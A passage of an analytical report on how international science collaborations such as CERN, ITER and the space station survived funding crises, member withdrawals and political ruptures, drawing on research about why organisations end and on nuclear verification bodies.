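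But no national programme of this size can replace experience of building and running a reactor on ITER's scale. Ian Chapman, then head of UKAEA, welcomed the certainty of the decision but also said "there's a huge amount that we would benefit from being in ITER", ITER reported. The refusal was reasonable given Britain's position by 2023. The lost contracts that ministers cited are a weaker argument for having left Euratom in the first place, since they resulted from leaving.

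### Could Britain rejoin from 2028?

The EU would like Britain to take part in the next Euratom programme, which begins in 2028. Elena Righi, the Commission's head of Euratom research, called "emphatically" for this at an event to celebrate JET in early 2024. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the research and training programme* (2025) covers both Euratom research for 2028 to 2032 and the European contribution to ITER. It includes a legal basis for countries outside the EU to associate. Evroux (2026) pointed out to members of the European Parliament in *Research and innovation* that Britain could use it.

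Bowie ruled out a formal return in 2024, before his party lost power. The Labour government has since put more money into Britain's own fusion programme. Its fusion strategy, *A New Energy Revolution* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026), promises over £2.5 billion over five years, more than half of it for a prototype power plant in Nottinghamshire. It also mentions fusion agreements with Canada, Germany, Japan and the United States. In September 2026 Britain announced further agreements with the United States, on computing and the regulation of fusion. Britain officially "remains open to collaboration with EU and ITER", according to slides from June 2026 published by Fusion CDT (2026), a doctoral training centre.

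Britain's relations with the EU have improved in other areas. *FAQ* (Edwicker, 2026) lists the main results of the summit on 20 November 2026 as agreements on food trade, carbon markets and a scheme for young people to live and work abroad. It is unclear whether formal talks on Euratom have begun.

If Britain returned to ITER in 2028, it would have missed most of the construction but not the main experiments, which are not due until 2039. British researchers know more than most about tritium because of JET, but some of the people who ran JET's last experiments will probably have retired by 2039.

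## How did the three projects get through funding crises?

The three projects got through their funding crises by running late, borrowing and giving up some of their plans, while their members went on paying enough to keep them going. CERN was less exposed than the other two because its members owe their subscriptions under a treaty, so a government that wants to stop paying has to leave. American money for the space station and ITER depends on yearly votes in Congress, and in 1993 the station came within one vote of cancellation in the House of Representatives. But CERN's subscriptions don't protect the separate money that governments provide for much of their physicists' research there, and Britain withdrew some of that money in 2025 and 2026.

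### How governments have tried to pay CERN less

CERN bases each member's contribution on its net national income, averaged over three recent years, and no member has to pay more than a quarter of the total. A country whose economy shrinks will therefore pay a smaller share after a few years without having to ask. The Council can also lower one country's contribution in special circumstances by a two-thirds vote.

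A government that still thinks membership costs too much can leave, as Spain left CERN in 1969. Few Spanish physicists used the laboratory at the time, and the government decided it was paying too much for what they got. When Spain rejoined in 1983, it also set up a national programme to train and fund particle physicists, so that it would get more out of its membership.

Austria came close to leaving CERN in 2009. Its science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced in May that the country would withdraw to save about €20 million a year. Physicists protested, and within two weeks the chancellor, Werner Faymann, overruled him. Leaving a treaty is a public decision that a head of government may have to defend, and it attracts much more attention than a funding agency declining to renew a grant.

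The other option is to persuade the Council to charge everybody less. In 1996 Germany, which was still paying for reunification, said it wanted to cut its contribution by 8% to 9%, and Britain asked for a similar cut. That December the Council lowered all subscriptions, by 7.5% at first and by 9.3% from 2001. At the same meeting it approved building the Large Hadron Collider in a single stage and allowed CERN to borrow, but it left almost nothing in reserve. The treaty obliges members to pay what the Council has agreed, but it doesn't prevent them from agreeing on too little.

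### The collider overrun of 2001

In autumn 2001, CERN's director-general, Luciano Maiani, surprised the members by telling them that the collider was about 480 million Swiss francs, or roughly 18%, over budget. Detectors, computing and other costs brought the gap to about 850 million francs.

CERN's members did not raise their subscriptions to cover the shortfall, so CERN borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank in 2002 and moved staff and money to the Large Hadron Collider from its other work. It cut research on future accelerators and suspended experiments at its older machines for 2005. CERN had planned to finish the collider in 2005, but it started up in September 2008.

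CERN could spread the cost over many years because it could count on the subscriptions to repay the loan. An agency funded by yearly appropriations would find that much harder. But part of the burden of keeping the main project going fell on physicists who had planned to use the older machines or design the next one.

### What Britain kept and what it cut

Britain's recent cuts are the clearest current test of what a subscription protects. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, pays Britain's CERN subscription through the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which also runs national laboratories and gives grants to university physicists. UKRI's total budget was rising, but the STFC's core budget was due to rise only from £835 million in 2025-26 to £842 million in 2029-30, and its costs were growing much faster.

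On 19 December 2025 UKRI told physicists planning an upgrade to CERN's LHCb experiment that it would not pay for the rest of their project. It had awarded them £49.4 million in 2022, of which they had spent about £5 million, according to Physics World's *CERN upgrade to LHCb experiment threatened by UK funding cuts*. LHCb studies why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. Without the upgrade, radiation damage will probably end the experiment in 2033, although the collider should run until about 2041.

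The STFC finished a wider review in July 2026. It kept all its international subscriptions in full and chose not to fund the LHCb upgrade from its own budget. UKRI published these costs, in millions of pounds:

| STFC costs | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | 2029-30 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| International facilities and infrastructure | 335 | 295 | 350 |
| Particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics | 206 | 199 | 193 |
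| Shared British facilities, such as lasers and neutron sources | 182 | 183 | 156 |
| National laboratories and estates | 145 | 181 | 167 |
| Total, including other items | 1,040 | 1,031 | 877 |

The international line rises by about 4% from its 2024-25 level. UKRI describes the change as a 19% increase, measured from 2025-26, when the timing of payments made costs unusually low. The line still grows from 32% of the STFC's costs in 2024-25 to 40% in 2029-30, partly because several building projects end.

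Britain's budget for particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics falls by 2.7% from its 2025-26 level, which was already a historical low according to PPAP (2026), an advisory panel of particle physicists. Because the STFC had also promised to protect the jobs of postdoctoral researchers, the panel understood this to mean a cut of about 10% for projects. Britain will finish its part of the ATLAS upgrade, expects to pay 80% of what it had planned for CMS, and will keep helping to run LHCb in its present form.

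Tim Gershon, who became LHCb's international spokesperson in July, told Physics World that paying the subscription without investing in the experiments was like heating a house and then "sitting outside in the cold". Kenzie made the same point in *Buckets, partitions, and a quiet crisis in UK fundamental physics*, arguing that treaty membership gives a country a place at the laboratory but does not pay for the detectors, staff and computing it needs to do research there. Both men work on LHCb and had a stake in the decision, but Spain had reached much the same conclusion in 1983.

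In 1968 Britain declined for economic reasons to help build CERN's next large accelerator, but it remained a member of CERN and joined the project two years later.

### Was the saving £162 million a year?

There was also a dispute over how much the STFC had to save. The Royal Astronomical Society said it needed to save about £162 million a year, but an STFC spokesman, Jake Gilmore, said this was the total over four years, according to Physics Today's *UK physical scientists brace for new round of funding cuts*.

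UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, tried to clear this up in *Open letter from Ian Chapman to research and innovation community*. He explained that the STFC had to bring its annual costs £162 million below the forecast by 2029-30, not save that much in every year before then. But he also called the savings "cumulative", which may have added to the confusion.

The later figures fit Chapman's explanation. The STFC expects to spend £877 million in 2029-30, and adding back £162 million gives £1,039 million, which matches the forecast of more than £1 billion a year that Banks reported in *Future of UK physics threatened by ‘ruinous’ funding cuts*. The astronomers were therefore right that the cut would be yearly once complete, but wrong if they meant it would apply in full from the start. Gilmore's version understates the cut, because savings that build up to £162 million a year would total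 more than that over four years.

### Should a treaty payment compete with grants?

After an earlier budget crisis at the STFC, the science minister Paul Drayson divided its money into three parts, for international subscriptions, British facilities and research. These "Drayson partitions" were meant to stop rising costs in one part from reducing the money for another. Patrick Vallance, the science minister in early 2026, and Chapman took a different view in a letter to the parliamentary science committee. Vallance (2026) argued that the CERN subscription is part of the cost of doing particle physics, so it should compete with physics grants. He thought it would be wrong to cut medical research because CERN had become more expensive.

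That is a reasonable principle, but William Barter, a physicist at the University of Edinburgh, and 39 colleagues replied that the subscriptions are set by treaty, outside UKRI's control. *Drayson Partitions* (Barter, 2026), their letter, argues that if subscriptions and grants share a budget, any short-term saving has to come from the grants. The letter also quotes a 2016 STFC plan that put the two in separate partitions, which makes it hard to maintain that the policy had always allowed the trade-off. The STFC's head, Michele Dougherty, told the committee that the partitions had "been eroded over time", Kenzie reported.

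However, the CERN subscription alone does not explain why the LHCb upgrade lost its funding. The £49.4 million was to come from UKRI's Infrastructure Fund, which serves all the sciences, and three other projects lost their money in the same round. About three months later, the fund awarded £51.2 million to a new cryogenic centre in Britain, slightly more than it had promised LHCb. Jon Butterworth, a physicist on ATLAS, also doubted that subscriptions were driving the STFC's wider problem. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that CERN's formula tends to cancel out changes in exchange rates, because a weaker pound lowers Britain's national income as CERN measures it. He blamed rising costs at the STFC's own laboratories (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The treaty did not cause the shortage, but it prevented UKRI and the STFC from cutting the subscription when they were looking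 for savings.

### A promise without a treaty

Vallance and Chapman wrote that Britain remained committed to CERN but that this "does not mean funding every project". They said the LHCb team had received money only for preparatory work and could apply again. Gershon replied that UKRI had approved a full project in 2022 and that the team first heard of a review when it learned the result (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from Tim Gershon, Department of physics, University of Warwick*, 2026). The minister's account has some support, since final approval still depended on a business case and available funding, but the other countries had planned their contributions around Britain's.

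Butterworth told the committee that those countries had no legal remedy because governments promise their contributions to experiments in memoranda of understanding, which commit them to their best efforts but are not binding. He called it a "trust-based system" and said it was unheard of for Britain to fail to meet such memoranda. If it did, another country would have to pay or the work would not happen.

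Gershon had warned early in 2026 that the upgrade would not happen without British money. But by July several other countries were ready to pay more than their normal share, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Professor Tim Gershon, University of Warwick and CERN LHCb Spokesperson* (2026), a summary of a letter from the experiment's two leaders. Britain is the largest partner, however, with a stake of about 20%, and its withdrawal had made the schedule uncertain. A smaller or later upgrade now seems more likely than the one planned.

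In August UKRI defended its decisions in a position statement. UKRI would spend £794 million on particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics over four years, on top of the subscriptions, according to its *What STFC is investing in*. This was the sum of the yearly amounts announced in July, so it included no new money. In the statement, UKRI promised money for the ATLAS and CMS upgrades and for running LHCb, but did not mention the LHCb upgrade.

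On 19 August, Barter, a physicist who had recently coordinated LHCb's British research, put the critics' case in *The Cuts to LHCb*. He wrote that UKRI's retreat had raised questions about "which promises our international partners can trust the UK to keep". He also said that partners were to have contributed almost five times as much as Britain. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the total cost of about £150 million reported in Physics World, unless the two sources count staff or other costs differently.

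Lobbying has not reversed the cuts so far. Steve Rotheram, the mayor of the Liverpool City Region, and the physicist Brian Cox asked the chancellor to reverse them, according to Times Higher Education's *Burnham ally urges chancellor to reverse physics cuts* (2026). The late-October Budget did not rescue the STFC's projects, and it cut departments' capital budgets, which pay for research, by another 1% to help fund defence. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, estimated that the department responsible for UKRI would have around £1 billion less over four years. In November the Nobel laureates David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi joined an appeal to restore the LHCb money, according to Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI’s Cern funding withdrawal* (2026).

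### Why Congress kept the station and cancelled the Super Collider

Congress can end an American project quickly. On 23 June 1993, the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against cancelling the space station. By then NASA had spent about $11 billion on the station over nine years without launching any part of it, and President Clinton had just ordered a cheaper design.

The next day the House voted 280 to 150 to stop the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. Its ring would have been 87 kilometres long, more than three times the length of CERN's. The Senate tried to save it, but the House refused again in October and Congress cancelled the project. The government had spent about $2 billion and dug roughly 23 kilometres of tunnel. The expected cost had grown from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion.

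Foreign partners are one reason the station survived and the Super Collider did not. Canada, Japan and the European states had signed an agreement on the station in 1988 and were building parts for it. The Super Collider began as a national project, and its managers looked for foreign money later. They hoped for a large contribution from Japan, which never committed to one. Cancelling the station would have ended a project shared with allies, while cancelling the collider mostly hurt Americans. But members of Congress also had local reasons to treat the two differently, because the station's contractors were spread over many states and the collider's jobs were concentrated in Texas.

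Russia's entry probably helped the station survive in June 1994, when the House rejected another attempt to cancel it by 278 votes to 155. Supporters could now present the station as foreign policy, because it gave Russian rocket engineers peaceful work when the United States feared they would sell their skills to other countries. Russia's entry did not decide the June 1993 vote, because the United States and Russia announced their plan for a joint station only that September.

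The government of Russia, the new partner, then could not pay its contractors on time in the late 1990s, and the Zvezda module, where the first crews would live, reached orbit in July 2000, more than two years late. NASA sent Russia extra money and built a backup propulsion module in case Zvezda never launched. The other partners waited because replacing Russia would have taken even longer.

American particle physicists moved much of their work to CERN after the Super Collider was cancelled. The United States has contributed more than $500 million to CERN's current collider, according to Science|Business, but it has never become a member. Membership would require Congress to commit money beyond its yearly budget cycle, which Science|Business calls politically impossible.

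That leaves American work at CERN open to cuts every year. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed reducing the National Science Foundation's support for the collider from about $20.5 million to $12 million in the 2026 budget year. Bill Foster, a physicist in Congress, said the wider cuts to science raised doubts about whether the United States was a reliable partner. The administration also wanted to cut the space station's budget by about $500 million and reduce its crew.

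Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts. In July 2025 it set aside $1.25 billion for running the station over several years. The spending law of January 2026 gave the National Science Foundation about $8.75 billion, compared with the $3.9 billion the administration had requested, and gave NASA about $24.4 billion instead of the requested $18.8 billion. These totals do not determine how much reaches American physicists at CERN, because the foundation decides much of that itself. Yearly votes on funding allowed the administration to propose the cuts and Congress to refuse them.

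### How ITER survived American exits and its own costs

The United States left ITER in the late 1990s because Congress no longer wanted to pay for a reactor that might cost $10 billion and had no site. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and redesigned the machine to cost about half as much, with a lower fusion output. They finished the new design in 2001. President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would return. China and South Korea joined that year and India in 2005.

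The exit therefore helped ITER as well as harming it, because it forced the remaining members to design something they could afford. ITER could also cope with the loss fairly easily, because it was still being designed and no member had promised to build any parts.

In December 2007, two months after the ITER Agreement came into force, Congress provided only $10.7 million of the $160 million requested for the American share in 2008, and none of that was for building parts. The United States remained a member, and the other members, who could not force it to pay, kept working. Congress provided $124 million the following year. Senate committees tried several times in the 2010s to end the payments, but the House restored them. The treaty did not make Congress pay on time, but it gave the project's supporters an argument for catching up on payments.

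ITER's rising costs were a bigger threat than any one missed payment. When the members signed in 2006, they expected construction to take about ten years and cost about €5 billion. By 2010 the estimate had roughly tripled. The European Union capped its contribution up to 2020 at €6.6 billion in 2008 prices and covered an immediate gap partly with unspent money from other areas of its budget, including farming. In 2013 an outside review criticised ITER's management so severely that the council replaced the director-general. His successor, Bernard Bigot, produced a more realistic plan, which added at least €4 billion to the cost.

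ITER's 2024 plan added another €5 billion to the cost and scheduled research to start in 2034, with the main experiments five years later. ITER dropped the first, mostly symbolic plasma from the schedule to install more of the machine before starting. Technical faults and the pandemic caused much of the latest delay.

In-kind contributions helped keep ITER's members in the project through its funding crises. Because ITER credits parts at fixed values, each member's own agency has to pay for any overrun on them. No one had to ask seven parliaments for one very large sum, and most of the extra money went to companies at home. The total cost was also hard to see, which may have kept some governments from asking earlier whether the project was worth it.

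Leaving ITER also became less attractive once the treaty's withdrawal terms applied and construction was under way. The United States had left easily in the 1990s, before either was in place. Once factories in every member's territory were making parts for the same machine, unhappy governments generally changed the project's managers or schedule rather than leave.

### Who will pay for CERN's next collider?

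CERN's next project is too expensive to fund from its members' contributions alone. In May 2026 the Council unanimously backed the Future Circular Collider as the preferred successor to the present machine. It would be a 91-kilometre ring for studying the Higgs boson in detail. CERN has until the end of 2028 to find 15.3 billion Swiss francs, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026). That is more than twelve years of the members' present contributions. Construction would begin in the early 2030s, and the collider could start taking data around 2045.

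CERN can pay for part of this from its normal budget, as it did with the Large Hadron Collider, but it needs several billion francs more. Karl Jakobs, who led work on the European strategy for particle physics, thinks many members may be too short of money to raise their contributions, especially as they spend more on defence because of the war in Ukraine. The Breakthrough Prize Foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation and other donors have pledged $1 billion, about 5% of the cost. These are the first private donations to a major CERN project.

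Much of the rest may have to come from countries outside CERN, such as China, Japan and the United States. Yifang Wang, who leads a plan for a similar collider in China, says Chinese physicists will try to win their government's support for joining CERN's project. If CERN has not approved it by 2029, they will try again to build their own. None of these countries owes CERN a subscription, so each would have to promise its contribution separately, perhaps in components as well as money. CERN would depend on outside governments for a machine that takes decades to build and use, and the American contribution would go back to Congress every year.

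A cheaper version, with two experiments instead of four and no study of the top quark, would save only about 15%. Little else can be cut, because digging the tunnel takes more than a third of the money. CERN would have to commit to that expense before it could do any physics in the new ring.

Germany, the largest contributor, has been the most openly doubtful member. In 2024 Eckart Lilienthal of its research ministry told a meeting of physicists that Germany considered the planned collider unaffordable and would not pay more for it. Germany could support the strategy in May 2026 without dropping that objection, because the Council was choosing a preferred machine and did not ask anyone for money. If Germany holds to its position, it can pay its full subscription every year and still leave CERN unable to build the collider.

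## Are these three survivors typical of international organisations?

These three are not typical, although most international organisations also survive. CERN and ITER do scientific work and employ large staffs of their own, and such organisations end less often than others. All three projects are also well known partly because they lasted, which creates selection bias. If we look only at survivors, we cannot tell which features helped them survive, because failed projects may have had the same ones. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) makes the same criticism of research on NATO, which seldom compares the alliance with others that dissolved.

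### How often do organisations end?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni listed 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended, at an average age of 23.

That figure overstates how often cooperation stops, because 101 of the 218 merged with another organisation or handed their work to a successor. Only about a fifth of the 561 ended outright. In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) found a similar result in a sample of 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014. Of these, 36 (24%) died outright, and other organisations replaced or absorbed another 25. The two studies draw on the same underlying database, so they are not independent evidence.

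Large organisations survive more often. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 that have died since 1815. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra and colleagues, 2023) found that 21 of 26 major organisations that had ended partly lived on in other bodies, through their legal arrangements or assets.

The space station would not appear in any of these counts, because its partners never set up a common secretariat or budget. The figures are therefore a better guide to CERN and ITER.

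### Which organisations last longest?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used survival analysis to compare how quickly different types of organisation ended, allowing for how long each had already lasted. Technical and scientific organisations ended at a rate about 40% lower than economic ones. If mergers and successors count as survival, technical and scientific organisations ended at about half the rate of economic ones, and security organisations ended about 80% faster than economic ones, which is nearly four times the rate for technical and scientific organisations. An organisation that checked whether states were keeping an AI agreement would be a security body, so CERN's record is probably too optimistic a guide to its chances of survival.

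The First World War shows the same pattern on a small scale. Of the organisations that existed in 1914, only two of the 19 technical ones had ended by 1929, compared with six of the ten economic ones and both security ones.

One wartime survivor was the European Commission for Control of the Danube, which kept the river open to shipping and had its own ships and treasury. It passed the legal test of survival but failed the membership test, because Russia, Austria, Germany and Turkey lost their seats after the war.

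Organisations with more members also lasted longer, but this could be because successful organisations attract members. Scientific bodies may last because governments give them less contentious work rather than because they are better designed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni presents the study as exploratory and does not claim to have tested causes.

Debre and Dijkstra looked more directly at design. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff died at a rate 77% to 89% lower than that of smaller ones, depending on the period studied. Staff can help members find compromises, and can look for money elsewhere. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, for example, the agency persuaded other governments to pledge more.

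But governments may also hire large staffs for organisations they already intend to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra do not settle the cause. Records were poor for many of the defunct organisations, and the researchers classed an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy. That could make small organisations look more fragile than they were.

The study found no sign that clauses on withdrawal or amendment helped organisations survive. It recorded only whether a treaty had such a clause, not how strict the terms were, so the finding is at most weak evidence against the argument that ITER's strict withdrawal terms protect it. About three-quarters of the organisations had these clauses, which also left little variation to study.

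The two studies differ on the effect of political shocks. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that a quarter or more of all existing organisations ended in each of the 1930s and 1940s, and a follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of organisations ending. Debre and Dijkstra found no clear effect from armed disputes between members or from falling national incomes. Only four large organisations in their sample ended, three of them after major upheavals: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, lost out to UNESCO in a fast-changing field. Shocks may therefore be most dangerous to small organisations, and a shock may have to be close in scale to a world war or the collapse of a bloc to end a large one.

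Three of the features in the table are associated with survival in one or both studies. For the fourth, age, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations were most at risk in their first three decades and that the risk levelled off at around 50 years.

| Feature | CERN | ITER | Space station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific or technical work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than 50 central staff | Yes | Yes | No central secretariat |
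| Number of members | 25 states | 7 | 5 partners |
| Time since the treaty took effect | 72 years | 19 years | 25 years |

CERN looks the safest of the three, although European organisations as a group have ended more often than global ones. ITER is younger and has few members.

### Organisations that exist but do little

Many international organisations keep operating but achieve little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. Gray counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. About 52% were alive and 10% were dead. The remaining 38% were "zombies", which still operated but whose members traded less than the model predicted.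 The Arab Maghreb Union in North Africa, for instance, went 18 years without a full meeting.

Organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff could act independently and worked in an attractive city. Gray measured attractiveness by the extra pay that American diplomats receive for hardship postings. These are only correlations, and trade is a rough measure of what an organisation achieves, since hostile neighbours may trade little even if the organisation's staff are good. The percentages also may not apply to scientific bodies.

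The distinction between living and zombie organisations still applies to these three. CERN and the space station are clearly active, but ITER is harder to judge because it has yet to make any plasma. In a 2026 policy brief, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past, and distinguishes life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. By this test ITER counts as alive, because its members are still delivering parts and assembly has sped up.

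### What happens when members leave

Governments threaten to leave international organisations much more often than they actually leave. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. By some calculations, governments carry out only about one threat in ten. Austria's two-week plan to leave CERN and Russia's repeated talk of leaving the space station were therefore quite ordinary.

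Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, or when their power was declining. Populist and nationalist governments were not consistently more likely to leave. About half of the countries that left eventually rejoined, as Spain did at CERN and the United States at ITER. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission twice and rejoined both times.

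States can leave an organisation as a way to bargain, but leaving alone seldom wins deep reform. Threatening to leave sometimes works better. In 2018 the United States said it would leave the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs and then stayed. *Between Crisis and Revival* found that when exits or threats led to change in regional organisations, the change often strengthened the institution. These results don't prove that the exit caused the reform, because an organisation under enough pressure to lose a member may have been about to change anyway.

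Withdrawals rarely kill organisations. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), the same two researchers studied 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 and found that only 7% of deaths came after a withdrawal. Death was about five times as likely in the year after a founding member left. But fewer than 1% of organisations died in an average year, so the risk after a founder left was still only around 4%. The fivefold estimate probably rests on a handful of deaths, and some founders may have left because the organisation was already failing.

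Organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. The researchers suggest that the country may return, or that the remaining members may reform the organisation or find it easier to agree. This result is also fragile, because the estimate is so extreme that probably no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit.

A chapter of *Exit from International Organizations* found that leaving an economic organisation hurt a country's reputation but had limited material consequences on average. ITER's withdrawal terms, by contrast, are meant to make leaving much more costly.

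Counts of withdrawals would also leave out serious ruptures such as CERN's break with Russia and Britain's departure from ITER, because neither country was a member in its own right.

### Two collaborations that broke

ExoMars, the European-Russian Mars mission, is a good comparison with the space station because the same agencies worked together on both. The European Space Agency (ESA) partnered with Russia in 2013, after NASA left an earlier version of the project to save money. Europe built a rover, Rosalind Franklin, that can drill two metres down to look for signs of past life. Russia was to provide the rocket, most of the landing platform, radioactive heaters and two of the rover's instruments.

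ESA's member governments suspended the mission on 17 March 2022, when the rover was ready and the launch was six months away. They formally ended the cooperation in July. Europe had a finished rover but no way to launch it, land it or keep it warm. The Russian landing platform was also meant to do its own research, and the instruments Belgium and Sweden had supplied for it lost their place on the mission.

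In November 2022 ESA's members agreed to pay for a European lander. NASA agreed in 2024 to provide the launch, braking engines and heaters, and a British-led instrument is replacing one of the Russian ones. The rover is now due to launch in late 2028, ten years later than the partners first planned, and to land in 2030. The mission now depends on the United States instead of Russia, which is also risky. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed dropping the American contribution, although NASA confirmed that November that it would go ahead.

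ExoMars had the mutual dependence that helped keep the space station partnership together, since neither side could have carried out the original mission alone. But stopping it brought no immediate penalty. The rover could wait in storage in Italy, whereas a sudden break on the station would have endangered the crew and a working laboratory. Russia also had no treaty seat from which to block the decision. The EU's sanctions exemption for cooperation in space came three weeks after the suspension and did not revive the mission.

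The station partnership continued while the Mars mission was collapsing. When ESA ended cooperation on the mission in July, Dmitry Rogozin, still the head of Roscosmos, told cosmonauts to stop using a European robotic arm on the station. Nine days later, a Russian and an Italian worked on the arm together during a spacewalk.

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), an earlier project, ended because of money problems and poor management. Its members set out in the 1960s to build a satellite rocket called Europa. Britain made the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, so no country could complete the rocket alone. By 1966 the estimated cost had more than doubled. Britain threatened to leave and got its share of the cost cut from about 39% to 27%, but two years later it said it would pay no more than it had already committed.

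ELDO's rocket, Europa, never put a satellite into orbit. ELDO's secretariat had too little authority over the national contractors to make the stages work together, and the members cancelled the rocket in 1973. Two years later ELDO merged with Europe's space research organisation to form ESA. France led the next European rocket, Ariane, and paid for most of it. Ariane flew successfully in 1979.

ELDO lacked the strong central management that CERN has always had and that NASA provides for much of the space station. It also had no working machine for its members to lose by stopping. ITER resembles ELDO more than CERN or the space station does, because its members build separate parts that have to fit together, it has no working machine yet, and it has had serious management problems. ITER's members have stricter obligations than ELDO's did and have already installed much of the hardware, but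 dividing up the work did not guarantee success in either case.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently left international organisations much faster than usual. In January 2025 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the World Health Organization, which took effect a year later. In February 2025 he ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the country belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025). That July the government said it would leave UNESCO for the third time, with effect from 31 December 2026.

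In January 2026 Trump announced plans to leave 66 more bodies, about half of them in the UN system. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, only a handful of these were among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the United States belongs to. Those few included the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Many of the others were forums, funds and programmes, and some, such as the UN University, have no member countries.

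None of the 66 runs a large shared scientific machine. Neither ITER nor the space station agreement was on the list. The list did include several scientific bodies, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research, and the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research. It also included the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which the United States helped to found in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

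ITER's absence from the list is only weak evidence that its withdrawal terms kept the United States in, because the administration also stayed in the World Bank and most other large organisations, which are easier to leave. American influence in these bodies is probably a better explanation, since the United States has the largest share of votes at the World Bank and a veto in the UN Security Council.

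These exits also weaken the finding that withdrawals have not become more common, because the data behind it end in 2022. The United States announced at least six withdrawals in about a year, counting the World Health Organization, UNESCO and the four formal organisations that the researchers name, while the whole world used to average three or four a year. Some of these US withdrawals may never take effect, and a later president could reverse others, as Joe Biden did with UNESCO in 2023.

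### How much can three survivors prove?

The survival of CERN, ITER and the space station is weaker evidence for their particular designs than it first appears. If 20% to 25% of organisations end outright, three chosen at random would all survive about 40% to 50% of the time, and scientific bodies with large staffs would probably do better. These three were also chosen because they survived, so the sample would contain only survivors whatever their rules were.

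Comparing partnerships that broke with ones that held is more useful. Russia lost its place at CERN but kept its seat at ITER, while Britain stayed in CERN but dropped out of ITER. Each country seems to have kept its place in one organisation because it was a full member there in its own right. Europe and Russia ended their ExoMars partnership but kept working together on the space station, which suggests that partners are more likely to stay if stopping would do immediate harm.

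The same country or agencies faced the same political dispute each time, so the dispute alone cannot explain why the results differed. But the partnerships also differed in other ways, such as their other members and the amount of money at stake.

None of these studies includes a similar count of large scientific projects, including those that, like ExoMars, never had their own organisation. The existing data would also leave out the cancelled Superconducting Super Collider. Big international science projects could therefore fail much more often than formal scientific organisations do.

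## What happened to verification bodies when a member turned against them?

Verification bodies, which check whether states keep an agreement, mostly survived when a member turned against them but lost much of their access to that member. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and has not seen Iran's bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) did better. After its members outvoted Russia, its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several chemical attacks. Russia cancelled its ratification of the nuclear test-ban treaty in 2023 but kept its monitoring stations running. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had no organisation of its own, and its inspections never resumed after a pause in 2020.

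### Why an inspectorate is a harder case than a laboratory

CERN could end its work with Russian institutes and give their tasks to other physicists. An inspectorate cannot replace a country it suspects. The member it most needs to keep also has the most reason to obstruct it, because a state with something to hide gains when inspectors leave. This may be one reason security organisations end more often than scientific ones.

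Expulsion is also a poor threat. It would punish the suspect but might give it an excuse to shut the inspectors out.

A state that ends inspections loses only some technical help from the inspectorate, whereas a partner that left the space station would have lost electricity or propulsion. The rewards for cooperating with inspections, such as fuel, trade and sanctions relief, come from other governments. Inspections therefore tend to depend on a wider political bargain that the inspectorate doesn't control.

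### What continuity of knowledge means

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses to bombs. These countries accept the checks when they join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and each signs a safeguards agreement that sets out the details.

Inspectors cannot watch every container all the time, so they measure the material once, close the container with a seal that shows tampering, and may point a camera at the room. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording has no gaps, they can still rely on the earlier measurement. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Some seals are electronic and log every opening and closing, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and where the state agrees, equipment can send data directly to the agency.

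A broken chain does not prove that anyone cheated. Inspectors can usually settle the question by measuring the material again, if the state lets them in and shows them all of it. But if a workshop makes parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the cameras are off, no later inspection can establish for certain how many it made. The longer the gap, the more the agency has to rely on the state's own account.

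### North Korea, 1993 to 2003

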